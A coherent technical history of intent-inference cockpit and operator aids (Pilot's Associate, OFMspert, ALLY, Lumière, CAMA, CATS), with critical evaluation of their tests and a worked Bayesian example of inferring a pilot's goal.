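Rouse and Hammer had also designed a method for finding out whether a bad display came from a misread plan. When the pilot objects to a display, the evaluator assumes the pilot is right. The evaluator then finds the information need that produced the display and the plan that produced the need, and asks whether the pilot agrees that the plan should be active.

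For example, the screen might show an airport map that the pilot does not want. If the pilot is landing, the inference was right and the link between the landing plan and the map is wrong, so the evaluator deletes the link and stops. If the pilot is not landing, the landing plan should not be on the active list. The evaluator then follows the graph search backwards, checking at each step whether the rule or the item below it was already wrong. The same procedure can trace a plan that should have become active but did not.

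If the pilot objects to a plan the computer has inferred, there is clearly a problem, but agreement only means that this question has not revealed one. Rouse and Hammer therefore wanted to add deliberately wrong questions, such as offering a display that the active plan should rule out. A pilot who rejected the display would give the knowledge base much stronger support. However, they found such questions hard to invent during the replay.

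They made little use of the tracing method either. They could take the first steps, but the trace often stopped at an information need that the knowledge base could not express. Asking which plan should have requested the friendly aircraft's position makes no sense if no plan could request it.

### Why the replay could not measure intent inference

Active plans came from inference and from planners' proposals that the pilot had accepted. Rouse and Hammer found that each source tended to hide the other's errors.

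Someone watching only the screens can miss a fault in the tactics planner or the intent program, because one can make up for the other. If the planner proposes an attack and the pilot accepts, the attack goes on the active list and the right displays appear, even if the intent program would never have recognised the attack from the pilot's actions. If the planner fails to propose a necessary evasive turn, the pilot may start one anyway, and the intent program may add the plan in time.

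Rouse and Hammer say the ideal test would have been to turn off the planners and see which plans the intent program could recognise by itself. The recorded data did not allow this because they already included the planners' proposals.

The log contains one clear failure of intent inference. The system proposed an "LO cell formation", a name the pilot did not recognise. Rouse and Hammer thought the name probably suggested two aircraft flying so close together that they look like one on radar. The software used the name for a different formation, in which the second aircraft follows several miles behind and keeps its place by radar. The intent program had also failed to identify the formation the two aircraft were already flying. This was a miss, in the terms used earlier, but one example is not enough to estimate an error rate.

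Measuring how accurately the computer inferred intent would require knowing what the pilot intended at many points in the mission and comparing that with the active list. The replay could not provide this, because the computer was interpreting the actions of someone demonstrating the system, and the evaluator judging the displays was watching that person's flight. Even if the evaluator approved a display, that would be weak evidence that the computer had inferred the right plan, since two plans can call for the same map.

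The test also cannot show whether the aid improved flying or decisions, because the evaluating pilot could not act. It covered only one pilot and one mission, so it cannot show how often other crews would find problems. The pilot already knew the system, so his reactions are a poor guide to those of newcomers. Rouse and Hammer acknowledge the small sample and present the test mainly as a trial of their method. The test does show convincingly that correct inference would not have been enough, because even if the computer had recognised the escort plan perfectly, it could not have used that plan to request the positions of the friendly aircraft.

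There appears to be no published figure for how often Pilot's Associate inferred a pilot's intent correctly. Lockheed's test programme, which was much broader than the one-pilot replay, might have produced one. *Verification and validation testing of the Pilot's Associate* (Geddes, 1991) lists simulated combat, tests of individual software units, real-time performance tests and an evaluation of operational performance with people in the cockpit. However, a measure of mission performance would not show how much of the result came from good inference rather than good planning.

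### Running fast enough to be useful

Speed was a serious problem for both teams. Banks and Lizza concentrate on Lockheed's air-to-air system. The AGARD paper covers McDonnell Douglas's air-to-ground system and gives the clearest figures.

In June 1988, that system took about two hours to process one minute of simulated flight. The fully integrated software covered only one of the six planned mission segments. The team had designed it for a massively parallel computer that did not yet exist. They had split the knowledge into very small rules, and the program modules had to wait for one another at every step, which made even testing almost impossible.

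The team rebuilt much of the system in five months for a demonstration scheduled for February 1989. They grouped the knowledge into larger units, replaced some rules with ordinary code and let the modules run without waiting for one another. They aimed to run at most ten times slower than real time, and the new version ran in real time in a full cockpit simulator.

Lizza and his co-authors describe this result cautiously, calling the 1989 system a "functional skeleton" and saying only that the improvement was impressive. The computer had spent several minutes calculating its maps of dangerous areas before the simulation began. Most of the work on the pilot interface had gone into managing displays, and most of its other functions existed only in outline. The design included a pilot intent function, but a real-time run of such an incomplete system is poor evidence that full intent inference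 would have run in real time.

By October 1990, the system could update its danger maps during the mission. It still lacked the depth of a complete aid, and the paper qualifies its account of the system's speed for that reason. By then the team had concluded that faster processors alone would not solve the problem. They wanted the software to recognise deadlines and produce an acceptable answer when it had no time to find the best one.

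### The cost of the knowledge

Christopher Miller and Victor Riley of Honeywell, also writing in Taylor and Reising, call knowledge engineering perhaps the largest problem in developing an associate. Several modules needed their own versions of the same plan. The tactics planner's version covered how to carry out an attack, and the pilot interface's version covered what information the attack required. Different engineers wrote these versions and had to keep them consistent. New weapons and tactics made parts of them out of date.

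Honeywell tried to automate some of this work with a program that learned from pilots in a simulator. The program looked for cases in which a pilot used a method missing from the system to achieve a goal already represented in it. It then generated an explanation of why the pilot's actions had succeeded, generalised it and turned it into a new plan for the tactics planner. It also produced a matching list of information needs for the pilot interface.

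This cut the time needed to add a tactical plan from about a week to about an hour. Human raters judged the program's information lists to be as accurate as those written by engineers, and more complete and consistent. The work mainly covered ways of defeating surface-to-air missile sites, so it doesn't show that the method would work across a whole mission. The method offered a quicker way to add plans missing from the plan-goal graph, but it probably would not have filled the worst gaps in the replay without further work, because those involved kinds of information that the knowledge base could not express.

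### What pilots said they would accept

Zenyuh and his colleagues interviewed pilots during the programme about how an associate should behave. The pilots wanted it to follow their lead and never seize control, and they wanted to be able to override it at any time and switch off any part of it. For instance, they might turn off error monitoring while trying something unconventional, when a program built around standard plans would be most likely to flag a deliberate action as an error.

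McDonnell Douglas's programme had a similar policy. In the AGARD volume, the recorded reply to an audience question about pilot creativity was that the system must not force the pilot to lead the computer. If the system could no longer follow what the pilot was doing, it should give what support it could and otherwise "remain quiet and non-intrusive" until it caught up. This is a sensible way to limit the harm from a misread plan, but it only works if the system detects that it can't follow the pilot. If it had found a plausible but wrong explanation for the pilot's actions, nothing would trigger it to go quiet.

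The interviews are better evidence of what pilots thought they wanted than of what they would have used. Miller and Riley observed in 1994 that no associate had yet been used enough to serve as a test case.

Zenyuh and colleagues drew a more radical conclusion from their experience with Pilot's Associate. They had expected to guide the aid's behaviour with models of the pilot's intentions, workload and attention, but came to think such models were ineffective because they depended on mental states the machine could not observe. Hammer, one of the four, had himself worked on the interface that contained the intent model. Pilots also told the group that they would accept help more readily if it depended on things they could see for themselves, such as the state of the aircraft.

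Their alternative was to write rules for specific situations. One rule was that the landing gear should be fully extended on final approach. If it wasn't, the aid would warn the pilot, whatever the reason. Their prototype of this approach, the Hazard Monitor, could, for example, check that an airliner's crew had reset the altimeter when climbing or descending through 18,000 feet. If they hadn't, it would respond more strongly as the aircraft moved further past that height.

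Such rules are easier for a pilot to predict than an inferred plan, and they need much less knowledge. But they bring back the problem intent inference was supposed to solve, since a pilot deliberately making a belly landing would be warned to lower the gear unless the engineers had thought to write an exception.

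## OFMspert: inferring operators' intentions in satellite control, 1986–1990

Christine Mitchell's group at Georgia Tech built OFMspert (Operator Function Model expert system) in the second half of the 1980s to infer the intentions of satellite controllers. In 1988 the group reported two tests comparing the system's inferences with what the controllers actually intended, a comparison that is missing for Pilot's Associate. These tests were among the earliest controlled validations of intent inference. The group later applied the method to the cockpit, first in a thesis by Verfurth (1991), *Modeling the pilots and constructing an intent inferencer for a Boeing 727*, and then in the Crew Activity Tracking System for airline crews.

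The satellite controllers worked on GT-MSOCC, a simulation of a control centre at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. It covered 16 satellites and the Space Shuttle, and could support five missions at once. Each contact with a spacecraft lasted about ten minutes. During a contact, data passed over a communications line and through a chain of computers and recorders to that spacecraft's own control room. Software set up most of these chains from a schedule. The operator watched the data, replaced failed equipment, fixed problems with the schedule and answered requests for extra contacts.

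Like an airline pilot with the autopilot on, the operator mostly supervised automation and handled several tasks at once. But a computer could follow this work more easily than flying, because operators acted only by typing commands and calling up display pages, which gave the program a list of separate, clearly labelled actions.

### The operator function model

An operator function model is a network of the operator's activities at four levels. Functions, the main parts of the job, break down into subfunctions, then tasks, then actions. Conditions on the links between activities specify the events that make an activity relevant or end it.

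In *Operator Function Modeling*, Mitchell (1990) describes four functions for the satellite operator. The default is to control the current missions. When an extra contact is requested, the operator must find free equipment and set up the chain by hand. When the automatic scheduler sends an error message, the operator must find a substitute for the unavailable equipment. When a mission that the operator set up by hand has finished, the operator must take its chain apart. This function has the highest priority because no other spacecraft can use the equipment until it is done.

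Each node in the network is a finite-state automaton, meaning it has a fixed set of states and switches between them in response to events. Several activities at the same level can be active at once, so the model predicts a set of reasonable activities rather than a single next step.

The model is also prescriptive, in that it represents what the operator should attend to given the state of the system. Rouse and Hammer warned against building a recogniser from rules about what pilots ought to do, but the Georgia Tech group deliberately did something similar. The approach is reasonable for trained operators who mostly do the job as designed, and it makes neglected tasks easy to spot. It is less suited to detecting when an operator has some other purpose.

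### One equipment failure on the blackboard

ACTIN (Actions Interpreter) was the part of OFMspert that inferred intent. It used a blackboard with four levels (goals, plans, tasks and actions) that corresponded to those of the operator function model. A goal was a function that events had made current, and ACTIN posted it whether or not the operator had noticed.

ACTIN posts goals, plans and tasks on the blackboard in response to system events, and adds the operator's actions below them. A stored table lists the kinds of task that each kind of action can support. When the operator acts, ACTIN infers the intent by linking the action to every matching task on the blackboard.

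Patricia Jones, Mitchell and Kenneth Rubin worked through an example in a 1988 report that Mitchell (1989) includes in *Human-Computer Interaction in Distributed Supervisory Control Tasks*. When the automatic system sets up a mission called PM, ACTIN posts the goal of controlling that mission, with one plan for monitoring its data and another for monitoring its hardware. The data plan has two tasks, checking the data reaching the control room and checking the data at the other endpoints of the chain. The hardware plan has one task, checking equipment status. When a second mission, GEO, starts, ACTIN posts the same kind of goal, plans and tasks for it.

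The operator then calls up the main telemetry page, which shows data reaching the control rooms. ACTIN links this request to the control-room checks for both PM and GEO. It links a request for a more detailed telemetry page to both missions' endpoint checks.

Next, a recorder processor called RUP2, which PM is using, fails. ACTIN posts a plan to replace it, with four tasks:

- find a replacement that is free now
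- find out how much longer the mission will last
- find a replacement that no other mission has booked
- give the replace command

The operator calls up the main telemetry page again. The situation has changed, and the page can now also help the operator find the mission's remaining time, so ACTIN links the request to three tasks: the control-room checks for PM and GEO, and the search for the remaining time. When the operator asks for the schedule of another recorder processor, RUP1, ACTIN links the request to finding an unbooked replacement.

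Finally, the operator asks for the schedule of a communications line, NAS5. The blackboard contains a task to find unbooked equipment, but that task concerns recorder processors, so ACTIN leaves the request unlinked. In the 1988 account, ACTIN tried to link an action only when it arrived. By 1990, Mitchell was describing a list of unexplained actions that the program rechecked as new events and actions came in.

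The group called linking an action to every suitable task "maximal connectivity". This approach assumes that operators take as much information as they can from each page. ACTIN assesses how well operators are doing by counting the actions that support each task, so an operator who opened the telemetry page only to find PM's remaining time would also get credit for checking both missions' data. The program would have inferred two purposes the operator did not have, and these false inferences could hide a missed check.

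### Expecting an action or searching from it

OPAL, the submarine program, stopped searching upward when it found a path to an active plan or goal. ACTIN searched much less because events had already put the candidate tasks on the blackboard. It also kept every matching explanation instead of only the first, although it did not rank them.

Posting tasks in advance lets the program detect when an operator does nothing. If equipment fails and the operator takes no action that supports the replacement plan, a reminder is justified. An upward search can't detect inaction because it starts from something the operator has done.

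The disadvantage is that ACTIN mostly explained actions that events had led it to expect. An operator might sensibly look at the NAS5 schedule to prepare for a contact due in ten minutes, before any event had posted a task for it. ACTIN could occasionally infer a higher-level activity from actions alone, but events supplied most of what was on the blackboard.

ACTIN also used events to remove plans, keeping each plan on the blackboard until an event, such as the end of a contact, showed for certain that it was obsolete. This was simpler than detecting that a pilot has silently dropped a plan, partly because satellite contacts have definite endings. However, the blackboard recorded only which jobs were still open, so it could not show whether the operator still meant to finish them.

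### Testing ACTIN against people

The researchers counted an inference as correct if ACTIN linked an action to the same tasks as a person did. Mitchell's final report describes the two ways they made this comparison.

In one comparison, a domain expert interpreted the actions of ten operators from the logs of each operator's last three sessions, 30 in all. The logs recorded every operator action and the complete state of the simulated system.

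The other used operators' own explanations. After five training sessions, two operators each controlled the simulation for seven sessions and said aloud why they were taking each action. If they gave no reason, the experimenter sometimes asked "Why?" Sessions lasted about 45 minutes.

The table shows how often ACTIN agreed with the people in each comparison, averaged across operators.

| Operator's action | Agreement with expert | Agreement with operators' explanations |
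|---|---|---|
| Configure a mission | 100% | 100% |
| Deconfigure a mission | 97.1% | 100% |
| Answer a support request | 91.4% | 96.2% |
| Reconfigure a mission | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Replace equipment | 75.3% | 94.8% |
| Open endpoint telemetry page | 100% | 76.5% |
| Open main telemetry page | 96.3% | 70.2% |
| Open interior telemetry page | 87.1% | 84.3% |
| Open mission schedule | 66.7% | 85.7% |
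| Open control-centre schedule | 50.3% | 75.5% |
| Open equipment schedule | 21.8% | 90.3% |
| Open events page | 17.7% | 53.9% |
| Open pending page | 16.7% | 33.3% |

The final report swaps the captions for these two sets of results. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Supervisory Control*, a set of slides from October 1988, labels the results correctly and gives counts for each operator that confirm the labels. By those counts, ACTIN matched the operators' explanations for 447 of 562 actions overall, or about 80%.

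For each operator and type of action, the researchers used a binomial test to check whether the number of matches differed from half, with 2.5% in each tail. Matches for requests for the main telemetry page were significantly above half for both operators, at 30 out of 42 and 40 out of 58. None of the explanation results was significantly below half, but some samples were too small for that to mean much, as the operators opened the pending page only nine times between them.

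Half is also an arbitrary standard. A program that picked at random among the model's dozen or more kinds of task would match far less often, but one that linked each action to everything plausible might match more often, depending on how the scorers treated extra links. If ACTIN linked a request to three tasks and the operator mentioned one, the scorers could reasonably count that as a match or a mismatch. Mitchell does not explain in the summary which rule the researchers used.

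### What the agreement figures mean

ACTIN did well on most commands, which were easier to interpret than page requests because each command in the model supports only one kind of task. A command to configure a mission is therefore much less ambiguous than a pilot's action of raising the landing gear. Even so, ACTIN matched the operators' explanations for only 13 of 23 reconfigure commands. Page requests are a better test of intent inference because an operator can open the same page for several reasons.

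Results were worst for pages that operators used to browse or plan ahead. Mitchell attributes many of the mismatches to the model's omission of planning and browsing. The group had drawn a planning function in the top level of the network but had not programmed it, because it was harder to break down into tasks than the other functions. One option was to treat any otherwise unexplained action as browsing, but then an operator who opened the wrong schedule by mistake would also seem to be browsing.

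The results of the two comparisons differ most for equipment schedules, where ACTIN matched the expert 22% of the time and the operators 90% of the time. The ten operators whose logs the expert read may have browsed these schedules more than the two who were speaking aloud, perhaps because having to justify each request discourages browsing. The expert may also have seen planning where the operators would have given an immediate reason. The comparisons used different operators and sessions, so the figures don't show which explanation is right.

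For the main telemetry page, by contrast, ACTIN agreed more with the expert (96%) than with the operators (70%). Like ACTIN, the expert worked from a record of the system's state and the operators' actions, so the two could agree on a plausible purpose that the operator did not have. I expect maximal connectivity to make this more likely on a page that serves several tasks at once.

The operators' explanations are therefore better evidence of what they intended, but they are imperfect because the experimenter had to turn their speech into a list of intentions. Sometimes an operator stated a purpose directly, but in other cases the experimenter worked it out from the information the operator went on to use, which is itself a form of intent inference. The study was part of Jones's master's thesis, and Jones had helped build OFMspert, so an independent scorer would have made the result more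 convincing.

I read these studies as evidence that ACTIN could usually connect a trained operator's actions to the right task when an event had called for that task. They are much weaker evidence that it could infer goals operators set for themselves.

### Using the model to help operators

James Bushman, an Air Force officer, extended OFMspert for a doctoral project so that it could control the simulation as well as interpret the operator's actions. The operator could assign tasks to the resulting associate, ALLY, with a mouse and menus.

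Mitchell (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering Models*, reports that earlier advice-giving aids at Georgia Tech consistently failed to improve performance, mainly because users did not ask for the advice or did not take it. The developers had to tone down one aid that recommended the next procedure because it annoyed people.

ALLY left most decisions with the operator, who could ask it to find a spare processor, to find one and install it, or to handle a whole support request. ALLY did only what the operator asked, but it used the operator function model to recognise when a larger job was unfinished. For example, after finding a replacement for a failed processor, it would offer to make the swap.

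Without being asked, ALLY also monitored the data continuously, looked for the cause of any problem, and reminded the operator of system requests that seemed to have gone unanswered. If the operator turned down its offer to help, it did not repeat the reminder, since the operator might have left the task undone on purpose. ALLY did not change the equipment by itself, so a wrong inference would usually result only in an unnecessary message.

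Bushman tested ALLY with ten undergraduate Air Force cadets, each of whom worked both with ALLY and with a trained human assistant. Each cadet completed 24 sessions:

- eight for basic training
- three for training with the human assistant, then four for data collection
- five for training with ALLY and four for data collection

That gave 40 data sessions with each kind of assistant. Two of the 16 performance measures differed significantly at the 0.10 level. With ALLY, operators responded faster to software failures that stopped the flow of data, and they gave more correct answers to requests for extra contacts.

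*ALLY*, a paper on the system, concludes in its abstract that operators did at least as well with ALLY as with a human associate, and sometimes better. I think this is a little too strong. If the two assistants were equally good, testing 16 measures at a threshold of 0.10 would still produce an average of 1.6 significant differences by chance. The lack of a difference on the other 14 measures is encouraging, but with only ten operators the experiment could have missed moderate differences in either direction.

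Mitchell also credits the better answers to contact requests to an unexpected cause, the cadets' extra checking of ALLY's planning. ALLY checked whether equipment would be free during one fixed period and could not work out that a mission would fit if the operator waited another 30 seconds. It could also approve a mission that no longer fitted by the time the operator set it up. The cadets knew about these mistakes and regularly checked its answers.

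The experiment shows that people could work productively with an associate built on an operator function model. It provides little evidence of how much intent inference contributed, because it included no version of ALLY with the inference switched off. Operators stated most of what they wanted through the menus, and ALLY's constant monitoring could have helped even if ACTIN had inferred nothing about them.

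Random variation in the data also sometimes led ALLY to report an equipment failure that had not happened or to miss a real one. Some cadets still found ways to work with ALLY so that together they detected software failures sooner than either could alone. ALLY could not anticipate schedule conflicts. The cadets who handled these best kept planning ahead themselves, while those who left the problem to ALLY made less use of their own ability to plan.

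The cadets found ALLY more efficient and the human assistant more natural. They liked being able to choose how much to delegate. According to Mitchell in *OFMspert*, they wanted more ways to talk with ALLY and to correct misunderstandings.

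## Weighing rival goals by probability, 1988–1998

The programs built for Pilot's Associate and OFMspert could explain an action, but did not measure how much more likely one explanation was than another. OPAL stopped at the first path that reached an active plan, and ACTIN linked an action to every matching task without ranking them. A designer who wants the computer to replace a pilot's map with another display needs to know whether the inferred plan is nearly certain or only slightly more likely than its rivals.

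Pynadath and Wellman (1995), in *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring*, illustrate the problem with an example from Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman, who studied how readers infer plans in stories. Jack packs a bag and goes to the airport. He may be taking a trip, or he may be about to bomb an aircraft. Most readers assume a trip, but Kautz's rule of preferring the fewest activities can't choose between them, because each explanation involves a single activity. *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* (2000) adds that a program needs the relative likelihood of the explanations to base decisions on them.

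### The 1988 prototype

*Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems*, a memorandum by Greg Cooper, Eric Horvitz and Renwick Curry for NASA's Ames Research Center, described a prototype that weighed a pilot's goals by probability. They wanted software to identify the pilot's leading goal at any moment so that it could choose which displays to show.

Their approach drew on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose nodes are uncertain quantities, such as the pilot's goal or a radar finding, and whose arrows show which quantities directly influence which others. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values in the nodes that point to it. Engineers usually fill in the tables from cause to effect, for example by estimating how often a pilot who is going around will raise the gear. The program then works from effect to cause. Running a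 rule backward in OPAL produced only a hypothesis, but the backward step is valid here because the calculation accounts for rival causes.

The prototype calculated the probability of each of three competing goals over a series of time periods. In one run, it used only the starting probabilities and the phase of flight. A second run added only two observations, one between periods 6 and 7 and the other between periods 7 and 8, and the probabilities changed in response. Evidence could also come from radar or from the crew's communication with air traffic control.

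The two runs show that the calculation responded to evidence, but not that the probabilities were right. Testing that would require comparing them with pilots' real intentions, as the Georgia Tech group did for satellite controllers.

The memorandum also reviewed the approach's limitations. Time was one difficulty. Cooper and Horvitz wrote a companion report with David Heckerman that same year, *A Method for Temporal Probabilistic Reasoning*, on inferring the probability of a current hypothesis from evidence that arrives over time. A decade later, Horvitz still cited their work for the point that reasoning explicitly about time makes both the model and the calculation much more complex.

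### One update by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal after the pilot has acted:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(action)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the action. P(action | goal) is the chance that a pilot with that goal would take the action. P(action) is the total chance of seeing the action across all the goals. Dividing by it makes the results add up to 1. Each result is a posterior.

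Suppose an aircraft is on approach and the pilot raises the landing gear. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Goal | Prior | Chance of raising the gear | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| Go around | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.83 |
| Deal with a gear fault | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.07 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.087, and dividing each entry by that total gives the posterior. Before the pilot touched the lever, landing was about 11 times as likely as going around. But a pilot who is going around is 90 times as likely to raise the gear as one who is landing, so going around is now 8 times as likely as landing.

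The gear fault stays in the calculation at 0.07, so later evidence can raise its probability, whereas a search that had settled on the go-around would have to undo that conclusion. Suppose a warning light shows that a wheel is not locked, and the chance of seeing the light is 0.90 with a gear fault and 0.01 with either of the other goals. A second update, using the posteriors as the new priors, raises the probability of a gear fault to 0.87.

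The second update assumes that, for any given goal, the light and the lever are independent of each other. If that is false, the program will count some evidence twice. Adding an arrow between the two observations in the network can avoid this, but someone then has to supply more probabilities.

### Where the priors come from

The posteriors also depend heavily on the priors. If the prior for going around falls from 0.08 to 0.01 and the prior for landing rises to 0.97, the same pilot behavior gives posteriors of 0.39 for landing, 0.36 for going around and 0.24 for a gear fault, so no goal is now clearly ahead.

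In *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, Charniak and Goldman (1989) changed one prior in a network, the probability that two things are the same, and got different interpretations of the same kind of evidence. With one setting, the network drew conclusions from little evidence, as readers do when they assume that every object in a story matters, while another setting made it require more evidence, as people do in ordinary life.

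A designer can make priors less arbitrary by calculating them from the situation. Pynadath and Wellman did this for drivers on a motorway. In their model, a slow car ahead raises the probability that the driver intends to overtake, even before the driver has moved the wheel. The 1988 prototype used the phase of flight in a similar way.

Pynadath and Wellman also point out that the situation affects a person's plan only through what the person believes about it. In their traffic model, they assume that drivers perceive everything correctly. That assumption would be risky in a cockpit, as Rouse and Hammer's example of the unlit "gear locked" light shows.

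### Letting old evidence fade

An action usually becomes less informative about a person's current goal as time passes. The thorough way to handle this is to give the network a copy of the goal for each moment, with arrows from each copy to the next. According to *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition*, the calculation this requires remains impractical for many plan recognition problems.

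Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998), in *The Lumière Project*, describe a shortcut they used at Microsoft to infer what Excel users were trying to do. Their model inferred only the user's present goal, and it made the probability of each observation depend on how long ago the action had happened. For some actions, experts set a horizon, measured in time or in further actions by the user. The action counted in full until the horizon passed, and then the probability moved gradually towards the value the model used when the action had not occurred. Where this change was exponential, the experts chose a half-life.

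The gear example shows why fading evidence needs care in an aircraft. The probability of seeing the gear raised is 0.90 during a go-around, 0.01 during a landing and 0.30 during a gear fault, so the probabilities of not seeing it are 0.10, 0.99 and 0.70. Halfway between seeing and not seeing, the figure is 0.50 for every goal. Evidence that has faded this far no longer favours any goal, and the probability of landing returns to 0.90. If the evidence fades further, the old action starts to count against a go-around.

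This may be reasonable for someone who searched a menu twenty clicks ago, but a pilot raises the gear only once in a go-around and may still be climbing a minute later. The designer would need a much longer horizon for the gear lever than for a page request. Fading is still less abrupt than OPAL's deadlines.

### From the cockpit to Excel

The cockpit prototype and Microsoft's software are linked by the people who worked on them and the methods they used. Horvitz worked on both, and Heckerman, who co-wrote the companion report, also worked on Lumière. The Lumière paper cites the 1988 memorandum as earlier research on tailoring displays for airline pilots. It also mentions Vista, a system that used Bayesian networks to choose information for flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control. It does not describe Lumière as a development of either system.

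Before building the software, the Lumière team tested whether people could work out what a user wanted. Experts in a separate room watched the user's screen and typed advice, which the user believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could often identify the user's goal, but they were typically unsure, and sometimes understood only after initial confusion.

When the experts gave bad advice, users took it seriously and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts read this as confirmation that they had guessed the user's goal correctly, and gave more advice in the same wrong direction. A cockpit aid that proposes a plan and then looks for signs of agreement could make the same mistake. With practice, the experts offered advice less readily and phrased it conditionally, as in "if you are trying to do x, then...".

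The studies also identified useful evidence, such as a user wandering through several menus, undoing a command, or pausing after a burst of activity. A pause can mean that the user is stuck or distracted. The network included both causes, along with the user's expertise and the difficulty of the task.

The team needed a special version of Excel to collect this evidence, because the ordinary one did not report enough of what users did. They also wrote a small language for turning raw events into meaningful ones, such as a scroll followed by several seconds without any action.

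The finished prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem and recognised about 600 terms in typed questions. It combined evidence from the user's words and actions, and kept a record of which tasks the user had mastered. It also calculated the probability that the user wanted help at all. When that probability passed a level the user had set, a small window offered help. If the user ignored the window, it displayed a brief apology and closed, and the prototype did not repeat the offer until its leading guesses changed.

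### What the Office Assistant left out

Microsoft demonstrated the prototype to its Office division in January 1994 and shipped the Office Assistant with Office 97 three years later. The paper calls the assistant a derivative of the research, but the abstract on Horvitz's page describes the prototypes only as the basis for "components of" the assistant.

Horvitz and colleagues report that the product covered far more goals, up to thousands in each application, but used shallower models. It kept no lasting record of the user's skills. It considered only the most recent events, and mostly simple ones rather than patterns over time. When a user typed a question, it ignored what the user had just been doing. It also did not calculate whether the user wanted help, so it showed the results of its inference only when the user asked for them.

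Many users disliked the Office Assistant, whose default character was an animated paperclip that became known as Clippy. They found it intrusive and its advice badly suited to what they were doing. For example, typing an address followed by "Dear" brought up an offer to help write a letter. Microsoft turned the assistant off by default in Office XP and removed it from Office 2007.

If Horvitz and colleagues' description is right, the product did not use Lumière's estimate of whether someone wanted help, so that estimate did not prompt Clippy's uninvited offers. Clippy's unpopularity is therefore weak evidence against inferring goals by probability. But the paper does not show that the full prototype would have done better. It gives no figures for how often Lumière inferred the right goal or how users reacted to its own uninvited offers.

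### Pilot error or a change of plan

In the gear example, the 0.10 probability left on landing is the chance that the pilot still means to land and has raised the gear by mistake, which calls for a warning rather than a new plan. Two assistants developed at the University of the German Armed Forces in Munich, CASSY and its military counterpart CAMA, were designed to distinguish errors from changes of intent. According to Lenz and Onken (2000), in *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions*, CAMA compared the pilot's actions with two models, one based on handbooks and air traffic rules and the other on the individual pilot's habits. It classified departures from the expected behaviour using the mission's objectives and the goals of the flight plan. It responded to an error with a warning and a proposed correction, and to a new intent by changing its own plan to match. For the classification,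 Lenz and Onken cite, among other work, a 1994 thesis on "heuristic classification", which suggests rules of thumb rather than Bayes' rule. Onken (1999), in *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA*, reports successful tests of CASSY in a German research aircraft, and the synopsis in Taylor and Reising gives 11 hours of flight testing, in which people generally considered its warnings justified. That suggests few false warnings, but doesn't show how many errors CASSY mistook for changes of plan. Ten German Air Force transport pilots each flew three simulated missions with CAMA in 1997 and 1998, and judged that it improved safety and mission efficiency. Lenz and Onken report those ratings but not how often CAMA correctly distinguished errors from changes of intent.

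## Tracking airline crews and detecting their errors, 1991–2003

The Georgia Tech group began applying OFMspert to cockpits with the Boeing 727, an older airliner without computer-driven displays. Verfurth's 1991 thesis modelled the pilot flying and the pilot not flying from cruise to approach, using data from a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The model left out the third crew member, the flight engineer, who mostly worked through checklists and monitored equipment.

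Govindaraj and Mitchell give an example from a descent near Denver in *Operator Modeling in Commercial Aviation*. The pilot flying announces the start of the descent, pulls the throttles back to idle a second later, and three seconds after that turns the knob that controls the rate of descent. The program links the knob turn to the task of changing speed by pitching the aircraft. This makes sense, because with the engines at idle a pilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose.

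Two expert pilots each reviewed 106 actions and found only nine wrong links. This test was fairly easy to pass because the experts could see the program's interpretation while giving their own, which makes agreement more likely, and because they were judging what other pilots had intended. The researchers had also concluded that flights with extensive autopilot use were the most suitable to model.

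The program's main difficulty was interpreting flying by hand. An operator function model changes state only when a definite event occurs, such as a change of radio frequency. A pilot flying a turn by hand makes a stream of small corrections, with no clear points at which the program can divide them into actions to match to tasks. Govindaraj and Mitchell still called the project a "successful first step", while Callantine and colleagues later wrote that it was less successful than the group had hoped. Both descriptions are fair, because the program interpreted separate actions well but navigating a 727 was mostly continuous work.

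### Why a glass cockpit suited the method

In a glass cockpit, computer-driven screens replace many of the dials, and pilots navigate mostly by instructing the autopilot. The crew of a Boeing 757 or 767 can program a route into the flight management system, a computer that calculates the path to follow. They can also set a target altitude, speed or heading on the mode control panel, just below the windscreen. They then push a button to choose an autoflight mode, a setting of the autopilot or autothrottle that determines which target the aircraft follows and how.

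The 757/767 has 25 of these modes, but the examples below need only three:

- ALT HOLD keeps the aircraft at its current altitude.
- FL CH (flight level change) climbs or descends quickly to the altitude set on the panel.
- VNAV (vertical navigation) follows the climb or descent programmed in the flight management system, which saves fuel.

FL CH and VNAV are often two plans for the same goal, since a pilot can use either to reach a new altitude. Neither will engage until the pilot sets an altitude on the panel other than the current one.

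These controls suited the Georgia Tech method because each button press or new setting is a separate event, like a satellite operator's command. The computer can also use the modes to check its inferences. If a pilot pushes the FL CH button and FL CH engages, the aircraft's data show what the press was for. Studying modes was also useful in practice because pilots sometimes lost track of which one was engaged and made mistakes as a result.

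### Activity tracking step by step

Todd Callantine developed the Crew Activity Tracking System (CATS) at Georgia Tech with Mitchell and Everett Palmer of NASA Ames. The first version, GT-CATS, tracked 757/767 pilots as they navigated with autoflight modes. Activity tracking means predicting the actions the context calls for and comparing them with what the crew does. It is a limited form of intent inference because it deals with the activities that intentions produce, not how people form them.

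CATS stores the flight plan as a series of targets, such as crossing a certain point at 250 knots and 6,000 feet. A clearance, an instruction or permission from air traffic control, can temporarily override part of a target. For example, if the controller asks for 230 knots, the speed target changes but the 6,000-foot restriction still applies.

CATS then compares these targets with the state of the aircraft and its autopilot, and summarises the result in a list of true-or-false statements. One statement is that the altitude set on the panel matches the cleared altitude. Engineers can use this statement in a rule without naming an altitude, so the same rule works for climbs to 6,000 and 16,000 feet.

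The rules belong to a tree of activities, based on the operator function model, that runs from flying the aircraft down to single actions such as turning a knob. CATS predicts an activity only if its conditions and those of every activity above it are true. For example, CATS predicts that a pilot will turn the altitude knob if the aircraft is more than 1,000 feet above the ground, the autopilot or its guidance display is on, and the altitude on the panel is wrong. As in the satellite model, several predictions can hold at once.

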